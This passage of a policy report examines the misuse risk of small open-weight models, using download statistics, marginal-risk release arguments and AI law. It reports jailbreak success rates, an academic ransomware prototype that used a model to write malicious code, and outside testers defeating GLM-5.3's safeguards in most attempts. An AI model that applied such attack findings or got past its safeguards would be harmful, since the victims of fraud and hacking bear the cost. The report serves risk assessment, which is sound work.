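Small models can clearly learn to refuse requests. Wang and colleagues tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters whose developers had trained them on examples of reasoning about safety. Attacks succeeded against them only 6.7% and 1.6% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a similar model without that training. Even the 28-million-parameter model explicitly refused 31 of 80 requests that it should not have answered. These figures do not measure how much usefulness the models gave up.

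How developers make a small model may matter more than its size. Li and colleagues found that one kind of attack succeeded 7.9% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B and 58.6% of the time after DeepSeek had trained the model on outputs from R1, although the parameter count stayed the same. Distillation is a common way to make small models, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from distilling without enough safety examples. Shrinking models by quantization caused no such loss of safety in tests by Wang and colleagues, and it made the Qwen2.5 models slightly harder to attack.

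Someone deploying a small model can add a filter, though filters have limits too. Llama Guard 3-1B, which Meta recommends for phones, roughly halved the success rate of most attacks but barely affected one of the more elaborate ones.

### PromptLock and the record of misuse

In August 2025, researchers at the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which they called the "first known AI-powered ransomware". Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first 'AI-powered' ransomware* reported that PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, a model then a few weeks old, to write its malicious code as it ran.

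PromptLock turned out to be a university experiment. Raz and colleagues at New York University created it and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, without clearly marking it as academic work. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* adds that it did not work outside the laboratory. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* confirms that it came from the university.

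Raz and colleagues tried both gpt-oss models on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, with ten sets of planted files for each. The experiment is a useful comparison of two model sizes on the same harmful task, though it is not evidence of criminal use.

| Result | 20B | 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files correctly identified | 63% | 69% |
| Runs in which the model extracted the files' contents | 90–100% | 10–40% |
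| Correct encryption code | 1 of 8 cases | Every case |

The larger model was better at finding files and at programming, but it often refused to read out private data. The smaller model refused less often but made more mistakes. Most of its encryption errors were minor, but the researchers note that a few could make files impossible to recover, even if the victim paid.

The experiment assumed that the criminal had already broken into the computer, which is the hardest part of an attack. The prototype could not spread, gain extra privileges or negotiate a ransom. The program was about 10 megabytes and sent its requests to a model on another machine, so the experiment shows little about malware with a built-in model.

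Criminal use is most clearly documented for image generators. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They don't give the models' sizes, but Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image generator of 2022, had only about a billion parameters and ran on home graphics cards. They also cite analyses that found numerous open models fine-tuned for harmful tasks. This is evidence that people are supplying such models and probably that others want them, but it doesn't measure how much harm the models have done.

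Some of the best-documented crimes involving language models used closed systems. Infosecurity Magazine describes a criminal who used Claude, a model that Anthropic keeps on its own servers, to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware. Providers can detect and publicize such cases, but nobody monitors a model on a private laptop. The shortage of known crimes with small open language models is therefore only weak evidence that such crimes are rare. Demonstrations don't settle how common they are either. Researchers showed that the smallest GPT-2 could write convincing fake reviews, but not that anyone was making money from it.

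### Why a serious attacker might not bother

Small models are less reliable, and jailbreak statistics can fail to show how bad their answers are. Wang and colleagues found that many of the weaker models repeated the same few phrases once they complied. When asked how to hurt someone, one version of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, offered only variations on using a sharp object. The classifier still counts such an answer as a successful attack. This is a good reason to discount the alarming figures for the oldest and weakest models in the study, but it applies less to newer models of the same size, which write far better.

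Attackers with money can also pay to use a more capable model. A hosted model's safeguards don't always stop them, as the Claude case shows, and anyone who can pay for a server can run a large open model. A small model therefore adds less for them than for the individuals and small groups that Raz and colleagues list among the likely users of their kind of ransomware, who may have only an ordinary computer and no experience writing malware.

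Many harms also require things that no model supplies. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organization, infrastructure, money and time. A model can provide some skill and knowledge and save some time, but it can't provide a laboratory, a pathogen or trustworthy accomplices. This reply is strong for weapons but much weaker for fraud, which may require only an email account and a way to collect the money.

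### Harms that need volume and harms that need skill

Small size probably raises the risk of spam, fake reviews and simple scams, where a failed attempt matters little and the sender can keep trying. In tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks on small models succeeded at least half the time on questions about fraud and economic harm, and somewhat less often on questions about malware, although the comparison is rough because each category had only five questions. These harms may also be the hardest to prevent by removing dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this method seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

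A person who makes abusive images at home avoids the filters and records of a hosted service. This privacy matters more than the number of images they can make, because each image is harmful in itself.

Small models can help with some parts of hacking. A 20-billion-parameter model could carry out most of a planned attack on a computer the attacker had already broken into, but even OpenAI's fine-tuned 120-billion-parameter model did not complete any simulated network attack unaided. A cheap model can do an attacker's routine work, which can make smaller victims worth attacking, but breaking into a well-defended network takes more skill than either model had in 2025.

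For biological weapons, a model's capability matters more than the number of people who use it. A small model is likely to be safer to release openly than a large one, as long as it can't give meaningful help with making them. If a model that runs on a laptop could ever give that help, the danger would be harder to contain than with a model that needs a data center, because people could run it cheaply and in private.

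## Which model sizes people download and fine-tune

The total harm from spam and simple scams depends partly on how many people have a model that can write them. The best public evidence of that number is the download counts on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. The smallest models there have by far the most downloads.

*Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (Bourdois, 2025) counts downloads as of October 1, 2025. The 50 companies, universities, individuals and other groups in the study accounted for 80% of the site's 45.4 billion downloads. Among models whose size Bourdois could determine, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters made up 92.48% of downloads, and those with fewer than 100 million, which are smaller than the smallest GPT-2, made up about 40%.

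In Hugging Face's August 2026 report, according to Wallstreetcn, models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and models above 100 billion for about 1%. In 2026 alone, models above 70 billion had 3% of downloads. The 83% covers only models whose pages state a parameter count, according to TheCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, whereas Bourdois looked up missing sizes by hand for the most popular models. So the difference between 92% and 83% doesn't show that people moved to larger models.

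Longpre, Akiki and colleagues tracked changes over time in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Hugging Face (2026) summarizes their result: the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few very large models are enough to produce this pattern. Suppose 97 of every 100 downloads are of a model with 0.4 billion parameters and the other three are of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The median is then 0.4 billion, but the mean is

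(97 × 0.4 + 3 × 671) / 100 ≈ 20.5 billion

The typical download hardly changed, even though some users had begun to download far larger models.

### Most of these files are not chatbots

These figures are a poor guide to how many people run small chatbots, because the most downloaded text models are encoders, which turn text into numbers. Chatbots are built on decoders, which write text. Bourdois found that text encoders had more than 45% of the downloads in the study and decoders had 9.5%. One common kind of encoder, the embedding model, gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, so a search engine can find a relevant page that shares no words with the query.

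The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. That is about 7 million a day, probably far more than people would produce by choosing files one at a time. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, examined the 3,000 most downloaded models in July and found that this one had 9.1% of their downloads.

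Wallstreetcn reports that 13 of the 25 most downloaded models of 2026 date from 2022 and that none came out in 2026. Only one of the 25 was also among the 25 with the most likes from users, so the models that software depends on are rarely the ones people talk about.

An embedding model can't write a phishing email at any size. Its risk is low because of what it does rather than its size, so a billion harmless downloads of it are not evidence that an equally small chat model is harmless.

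### What Hugging Face counts as a download

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from programs. Software companies often test their code automatically after every change, and each test may download the model again. Small models suit these tests because they load quickly, so the tests inflate their download counts the most.

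Download counts can also understate use. A company may download a model once, store it on its own servers and use it to answer millions of customers. People also get models from other sites, such as ModelScope. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from their data up to July 2025 but not from later months, so the recent figures may be noisier. They argue that the other evidence on use still follows the same trends as downloads. That seems right for the trend they mainly study, the shift from American to Chinese models, but the argument is weaker for model size.

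### Text-generating models by size

Lambert and Brand give a more useful picture of chat models because they leave out embedding models and image generators. They track about 1,500 prominent models that produce text. About 75% of downloads were still of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and those with 7 to 9 billion alone accounted for 33.8%. The typical small model in this group is much larger than the site-wide figures suggest.

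The next table uses their lists of the ten most downloaded models in each size class, as of May 23, 2026. The last column is the total for the ten models.

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Its downloads | Top ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen3-0.6B | 108M | 299M |
| 1–5B | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 207M | 844M |
| 7–9B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 152M | 650M |
| 10–50B | gpt-oss-20b | 68M | 276M |
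| 50–100B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 22M | 87M |
| 100–250B | gpt-oss-120b | 38M | 78M |
| 250B and above | DeepSeek-R1 | 25M | 119M |

Models above 100 billion parameters have about 8% of the downloads in this table, compared with 1% on the whole site.

Small models' combined downloads are also high partly because developers publish so many of them. Hugging Face tries to correct for this with data from Lambert's ATOM Project, which compares popular models with each other. Among the ten most downloaded models in each size group, the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the median model with over 100 billion. A similar calculation from the May lists gives about six times, or 85 million downloads against 14 million. The gap between individual models can be much wider. Lambert and Brand write that a 1.5-billion-parameter model routinely gets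 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion.

The combined total is the better measure of how much small models contribute to misuse overall. The four- to sixfold gap is more useful to a developer deciding whether to publish one more model, because it is closer to the extra reach that a popular small model gets.

To judge whether a new model is spreading unusually fast, Lambert and Brand compare it with others of similar size at the same age:

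RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here RAM stands for relative adoption metric, D is the number of downloads of model m by t days after release, and C₁₀ is the number for the tenth-ranked model in size class b at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B scored 7.0 after a week, 4.8 after a month and 4.1 after two months. With Lambert and Brand's reference values, these scores correspond to about 170,000, 2.4 million and 6 million downloads. A developer that discovered a serious flaw in such a model after two months would be trying to reach a very large number of copies, even if automated systems had made many of the downloads.

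Large models can also spread quickly compared with others of their size. After six months, gpt-oss-120b had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size class. Some developers also offer few small models. According to Wallstreetcn, models above 70 billion parameters made up nearly all of MiniMax's downloads in 2026, 88% of Moonshot's and 55% of DeepSeek's, but only 9% of Meta's and almost none of Google's or Microsoft's.

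### Fine-tuned and converted copies

People also publish modified versions of open models, and Hugging Face calls these versions derivatives. Some uploaders fine-tune a model for a new task, while others only convert it, often by quantizing it to fit on a home computer.

Alibaba's Qwen is now the most common base for derivative models. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in its March 2026 report and 151,448 in August. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year, and Google's models had 82,506 derivatives, according to the August report as quoted by Constellation Research. Hugging Face's Qwen count exceeded 170,000 in its fall report, published on November 30, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

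The totals depend heavily on which models are counted. In March, Hugging Face's count for Qwen exceeded 200,000 when it included every model whose uploader had tagged it with the name. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000, about twice Hugging Face's count that month. Lambert and Brand exclude simple conversions for local use and models with five or fewer downloads. By their measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

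A large number of derivatives doesn't mean many people use them. On Hugging Face, about 85.6% of all models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of downloads.

These counts group derivatives by the developer of the original model, not by its size, so the evidence about size is indirect. Bourdois found that individuals who upload quantized versions of other people's models accounted for 15.6% of downloads of models with at least 1 billion parameters. Two of them, TheBloke and Maziyar Panahi, together accounted for 17.7% of downloads of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and Panahi alone accounted for 15.5% of downloads of models above 7.5 billion. So people download quantized copies of both small and larger models.

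Many derivatives start from very large models too. Wallstreetcn reports that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise adapted versions of Chinese ones. By July, uploaders had converted the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 to GGUF, a file format for running models locally.

A derivative model can be downloaded as often as a flagship. By May 2026, the version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs had 24.7 million downloads, almost exactly as many as R1, which has about twenty times as many parameters.

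Outsiders also make most conversions. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the GGUF format, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published 54. People download GGUF versions of Qwen models about 39.6 million times a month, nearly twice as often as those of Gemma and more than five times as often as those of Llama. Quantization often leaves a model's refusals intact, according to tests of small models, but a developer that tests only its own files has not checked most of the versions people run at home.

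### Paid traffic favors larger models

Large models look much more important in data from services that host them. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to models from many developers, measures use in tokens, so a long report counts for more than a short answer. Lambert and Brand obtained its figures for each month's ten most used open models. In June 2025, two very large DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, handled 75.6% of those models' tokens. By January 2026, DeepSeek's share was 31.1%, and Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, released the month before, had reached 27.2%, though it was not a major model by downloads.

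The share of these tokens from Meta's models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, though the zero means only that no Meta model was in the monthly top ten. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was still the most downloaded text-generating model in its size class the following May.

More recent figures cover more of the market but don't break it down by model size. In July 2026, 龙 reported in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that the six most popular models on OpenRouter all came from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax. On Vercel, a platform for building and hosting websites, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June.

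Paid traffic probably understates the use of small models, while downloads overstate it. Someone who can run a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop has little reason to pay for access to it, and nothing they write with it locally appears in OpenRouter's figures. This unmeasured use is also the hardest to police. Neither source measures how much text small models produce in total.

### When the least tested size is the most popular

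In some model families, developers run their most serious tests mainly on the less popular models. If downloads were a fair measure of attempts at misuse, these would be the models that people try to misuse less often.

Meta ran its weapons-related tests on Llama 3.1 70B and 405B and applied the results to the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. By May 2026, the base and chat versions of the 1B model had a combined 121 million downloads, compared with 24.5 million for the two versions of the 405B. With that many downloads, the 1B would do about as much total harm as the 405B if each download did a fifth as much. OpenAI likewise ran its worst-case experiment on gpt-oss-120b, but the smaller gpt-oss-20b had 1.8 times as many downloads.

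People also use models with weak safeguards. Mistral first released its chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct, without moderation. Two later versions were among the ten most downloaded models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with 90 million downloads between them.

This popularity matters mainly for fraud and harassment, where a weak model can still be useful. If the 1B Llama can't help with biological weapons at all, its 121 million downloads don't increase the risk of a biological attack.

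Downloads are a poor measure of harmful attempts. A scammer can write a million messages with one copy of a model, and an automated test may download the same file thousands of times without harming anyone. The share of harmful users may also differ between model sizes, and download counts don't measure this. Some popular small models are meant to prevent harm, such as the detector of sexually explicit images that was the seventh most downloaded model on Hugging Face in October 2025.

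Before release, a developer can make a good guess about which sizes of a model will be popular, though it can't know how many people will misuse them. In the May 2026 lists, the smaller gpt-oss model led the larger one, Llama 3.1 8B led the 70B and 405B versions, and Qwen3-0.6B had about 25 times as many downloads as Qwen3-235B-A22B. The popularity of these smaller models strengthens the case for running automated tests on every size, especially for fraud, harassment and abusive content.

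## Justifying a release by what is already downloadable

A developer can expect millions of downloads and still argue that its model will do little harm, because anyone who wants to misuse it could already download something just as good. This is an argument about marginal risk. Zhang, citing a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, defines marginal risk as the degree to which a model increases risk beyond what is already within reach:

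marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Neither term includes a parameter count. A model with a trillion parameters may add no risk if a stronger one is already public, while a model with 4 billion may add a good deal if it is the first that can do some harmful task on a phone. A developer can make this argument about a model of any size, without presuming that small models are safe. Google made it for Gemma, which it expected to have a negligible effect, and OpenAI made it for the last step of GPT-2's release.

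The argument needs a baseline, meaning the models and tools that count as already available. Zhang warns that such comparisons can mislead because a shared baseline is often hard to establish. Suppose another company hosts a model that could help with an attack, but blocks most such requests. Whether attackers already have that help depends on how well that company's filters work.

### The Inkling assessment

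Thinking Machines, an American startup, makes this argument in detail in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It had released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. Its argument doesn't depend on size. The post gives no parameter count for either model, and readers can't tell from the name alone whether Inkling-Small would fit on a laptop.

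The company's own tests measured the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. To check for general misuse, the company made harmful requests directly and tested the models as agents with software tools. It also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Both models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

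Four outside organizations tested the model before its release. Scale AI looked for violations of Thinking Machines' rules for the model, and Handshake AI studied how it treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage by the model. According to Thinking Machines, the testers found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models and, where they assessed safeguards, did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

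Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. Those versions gave no new help either. Unlike OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, this experiment included the smaller model. But OpenAI also trained its model in biology and hacking, while Thinking Machines describes training only for compliance. Its result is therefore stronger evidence about what an attacker gains by removing refusals than about what one could gain by adding skills.

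The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. Outsiders can't easily check this because the post gives no scores, does not name the comparison models and does not define "material".

Thinking Machines recognized that matching existing models on capability is not enough to justify a release. It asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, the ease of customizing it, or its accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use. On access, it answered that comparable or stronger models were already downloadable. That answer works if people can run those models about as easily, but it would not work for a laptop model if every equally capable alternative needed a server. A developer of a small model should also compare it with the best model that already runs on the same hardware.

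### Small steps that add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a test measures how much a model helps with some harmful task, and a score of 100 means it gives a novice serious help. The best open model scores 40. Developers agree that an extra 5 points is immaterial, and every two months one of them releases a model that beats the previous best by 5 points.

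| Release | Months since the start | Score | Gain over the previous best | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| 4th | 8 | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| 8th | 16 | 80 | 5 | 40 |
| 12th | 24 | 100 | 5 | 60 |

After two years, the public has a model at the dangerous level. Every developer truthfully reported a gain of 5 points, but nobody assessed the total gain of 60 points. If the test has a margin of error of about 5 points, each developer may even report in good faith that there was no difference.

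Equal increases in a test score may also add unequal amounts of harm. An increase from 95 to 100 could add more harm than all the earlier increases combined if it lets a novice finish the task.

The least cautious developer can raise the baseline for everyone. If one company publishes a model that scores 70 without testing it, the next can publish one that scores 75 and describe the difference as 5 points. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel raise a similar concern about gpt-oss in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. OpenAI justified the release partly by comparing the model with others, which they call "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

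### What withholding a model would achieve

Defenders of the marginal argument can reply that if a model that scores 60 is already public, withholding another that scores 60 protects no one. It also deprives people of whatever the new model does better, such as running offline or working in a neglected language.

This reply is correct about a model that adds nothing, but it is weaker for one that adds a little, because that model becomes part of the next developer's baseline. A single developer can't stop the baseline from rising, since a competitor may publish a similar model anyway. Zhang notes that competitive and geopolitical pressures discourage any single developer from holding back.

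Another reply is that defenses improve too. Thinking Machines argues that a model held back today can become less risky as the world around it changes. In the example, if better defenses raised the score that counts as dangerous from 100 to 120 over the two years, the twelfth release would still be below it.

Hacking provides some support for this reply. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Those defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by Anthropic. Open models can also help defenders find vulnerabilities. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, says its GLM-5.3 found over 2,400 in 269 software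 projects (*Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model*, 2026).

The defenders with access to Mythos Preview had a head start because Anthropic withheld it from everyone else. Such head starts are shrinking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A software company can fix a flaw in that time, but its customers still have to install the fix. Other defenses are slower, and no patch can stop people from believing a well-written scam.

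### GLM-5.3 raises the baseline

The best open model for hacking changed twice in about ten weeks in the summer of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then outperformed it in CAISI's hacking tests. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and released its weights about two weeks later.

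GLM-5.3 is a large model, with 753 billion parameters by one report and about 700 billion by another. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, at 320 billion, which is still far too many for a consumer graphics card. GLM-5.3 matters to the argument about small models because it changed what developers of models of any size can cite as already downloadable.

In late September Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model it had withheld in April. CAISI separately compared GLM-5.3 with the best American results. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) collects the figures from both comparisons.

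| Tester and test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: complete attacks on a known browser flaw (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic: taking full control of open-source programs | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| CAISI: ExploitBench | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| CAISI: ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |

The ExploitBench figures differ so much because CAISI gave partial credit and took the best of three attempts, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview, and the small differences between them could be due to chance. In CAISI's tests, it is well behind the best American models, by about four months overall. A developer that counted closed models could call GLM-5.3 inferior to existing ones, even though it was a large advance on what anyone could already download.

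Vonk points out that Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in presenting open models as dangerous. But other testers also rank GLM-5.3 highest among open models. CAISI called it the most hacking-capable open-weight model to date. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

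eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the gains to further training, so the advance did not come from greater size. In Anthropic's test of whether a model can take control of programs, GLM-5.2 scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4%. Chance could explain a rise this small, but Anthropic interprets it as crossing a threshold. If Anthropic is right, this is a real case of a few points on a test marking a new kind of ability.

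Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was capable enough at finding and exploiting flaws to justify a two-week delay for safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights before. Despite the delay, Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique.

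### Has the higher baseline done harm?

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the study of downloads by model size, argued in the fall of 2026 that GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made Mythos Preview seem so alarming, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. He thought that even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, attacks would have accelerated, but risk would not have jumped suddenly.

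In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. He gives the example of a web page, built by Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, that could steal files from a Firefox user who merely visited it. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page, so the exploit is only one step in an attack.

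Two months of experience is some evidence against immediate catastrophe but weak evidence about lasting harm, since attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not learn which model an attacker used. It also covers only hacking. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangerous abilities from its hacking tests, and the same caution applies to this evidence.

### Making the comparison sound

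A developer could compare a new model with the best open model on a fixed earlier date, as well as with the best one available now. In the numerical example, this would have shown a gain of 20 points by the fourth release. The comparison with the earlier date should not decide a release by itself, because withholding a model still achieves nothing if an equal one is already open. But a large enough gain since that date could require someone to estimate the total harm directly. If the threshold were 15 points, the third release would reach it, with the best score at 55, still well below 100.

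An absolute limit would prevent the drift. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss when it checked that the 120B model stayed below its High level, as well as comparing it with other models. But it is difficult to prove that a model is below the limit. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction.

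This difficulty helps explain the appeal of marginal risk, since showing that two models score alike is much easier than showing that either is safe. Developers are therefore most likely to rely on the comparison when models are becoming dangerous, because that is when absolute risk is hardest to judge.

Ideally, someone other than the developer would set the limit. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that set stricter conditions for releasing more capable models. Zhang notes that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in 2024, and AISI, in 2025, both recognized restricting the release of frontier weights as one of the strongest possible safeguards. However, Zhang adds that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it.

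Thinking Machines proposes that developers widen access to a model more gradually, as evidence accumulates. Selected defenders would first use the model through a hosted service, then vetted users could fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and publication would come last, if at all. Unlike the steps in GPT-2's staged release, the steps before publication can be reversed, because the developer can still monitor users and cut them off. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence should allow or stop each step, so the plan doesn't solve the problem of the moving baseline.

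### What this means for small models

As the best downloadable models become more capable, almost any small model becomes easier to justify by comparison. Small models usually trail the best large open ones, and because of GLM-5.3, a developer can now describe more hacking ability as nothing new. But the claim that a model adds little risk is less reassuring than it was. When Google wrote in 2024 that Gemma would add negligible risk, the larger models it had in mind could do little serious hacking. A developer that makes the same claim today may be comparing its model with one that can build working attacks, so its model could add little risk and still be dangerous.

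At equal capability, a smaller model can pose more risk, because a model that runs on a laptop costs little to run and leaves no record with a provider. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.3 would need about 377 gigabytes of memory, roughly twenty times as much as Gemma 4 31B, so most users must rent a server or pay a hosting company.

For someone planning a single attack, the lack of any record would matter more than the savings in money, which may be modest. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 Flash turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack in eight hours, which would have cost about $20 at Z.ai's prices.

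It is uncertain how soon such a model might appear. Epoch AI found that models that can run on a single gaming graphics card take 6 to 12 months to match a new frontier model on general tests. If that held for hacking, such a model would match Mythos Preview by about April 2027. It could easily take longer, because long attacks demand more than general tests measure. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack.

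Small models have been good enough for fraud and fake reviews for years, so one more probably adds little risk unless it is much better or easier to use. The first open model able to give a novice serious help with biological weapons, whatever its size, would have no earlier equivalent to justify its release. Hacking lies between these cases. By the time a laptop model can do what GLM-5.3 does, people will have had the larger model for many months, and the extent of its misuse will give some indication of the danger. That evidence will mostly cover people who could rent or buy a server, but a laptop model would reach many others.

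## Compute and cost thresholds in AI law

When a developer justifies a release by comparing its model with others, it chooses the comparison itself. Lawmakers have wanted a measure that is easier to check, and most have chosen training compute, sometimes combined with the cost of training or the developer's revenue. Nearly every small model falls below their main thresholds. Lawmakers may exempt a model for reasons unrelated to its safety, so these exemptions are not necessarily official support for the presumption.

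| Law | Main thresholds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, and a definition requiring tens of billions of parameters | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties, about 10²³ for basic ones | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
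| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | As first passed, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Signed in December 2025 and since amended; takes effect in January 2027 |

### The American order and its parameter count

The 2023 executive order came closest to adopting the presumption. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that was trained on broad data, worked in many contexts, could pose a serious risk to security or public health, and contained "at least tens of billions of parameters". A model had to meet every condition, so one with 9 billion parameters fell outside the definition even if it could help someone build a weapon.

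The order's reporting rules relied on compute instead. Until the government settled on better criteria, companies had to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought that a specialized model could be dangerous with far less compute.

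Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that, after the revocation, the United States had voluntary guidelines but no enforceable federal framework for open-weight models. Congress was still considering one in late November 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two new proposals, a revised FRONTIER Act and a SAFE AI Act, neither of which had passed.

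### Two thresholds in Europe

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a group presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the group. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its parameter count, test results and number of users, so small models are not guaranteed an exemption.

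The lower threshold comes from guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act's preamble also sets a level of a billion parameters, far below the American order's tens of billions.

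Open-source models are exempt from the first two of these duties unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify, a model needs an open license, which under the Commission's guidelines cannot restrict use based on the number of users. Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 license has no such restriction, but Llama 3.2's license does, so it probably doesn't qualify. Meta may therefore have to do more paperwork for its 3-billion-parameter Llama than Google does for the far more capable Gemma 4 31B, regardless of which model is more dangerous. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

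### California's second attempt

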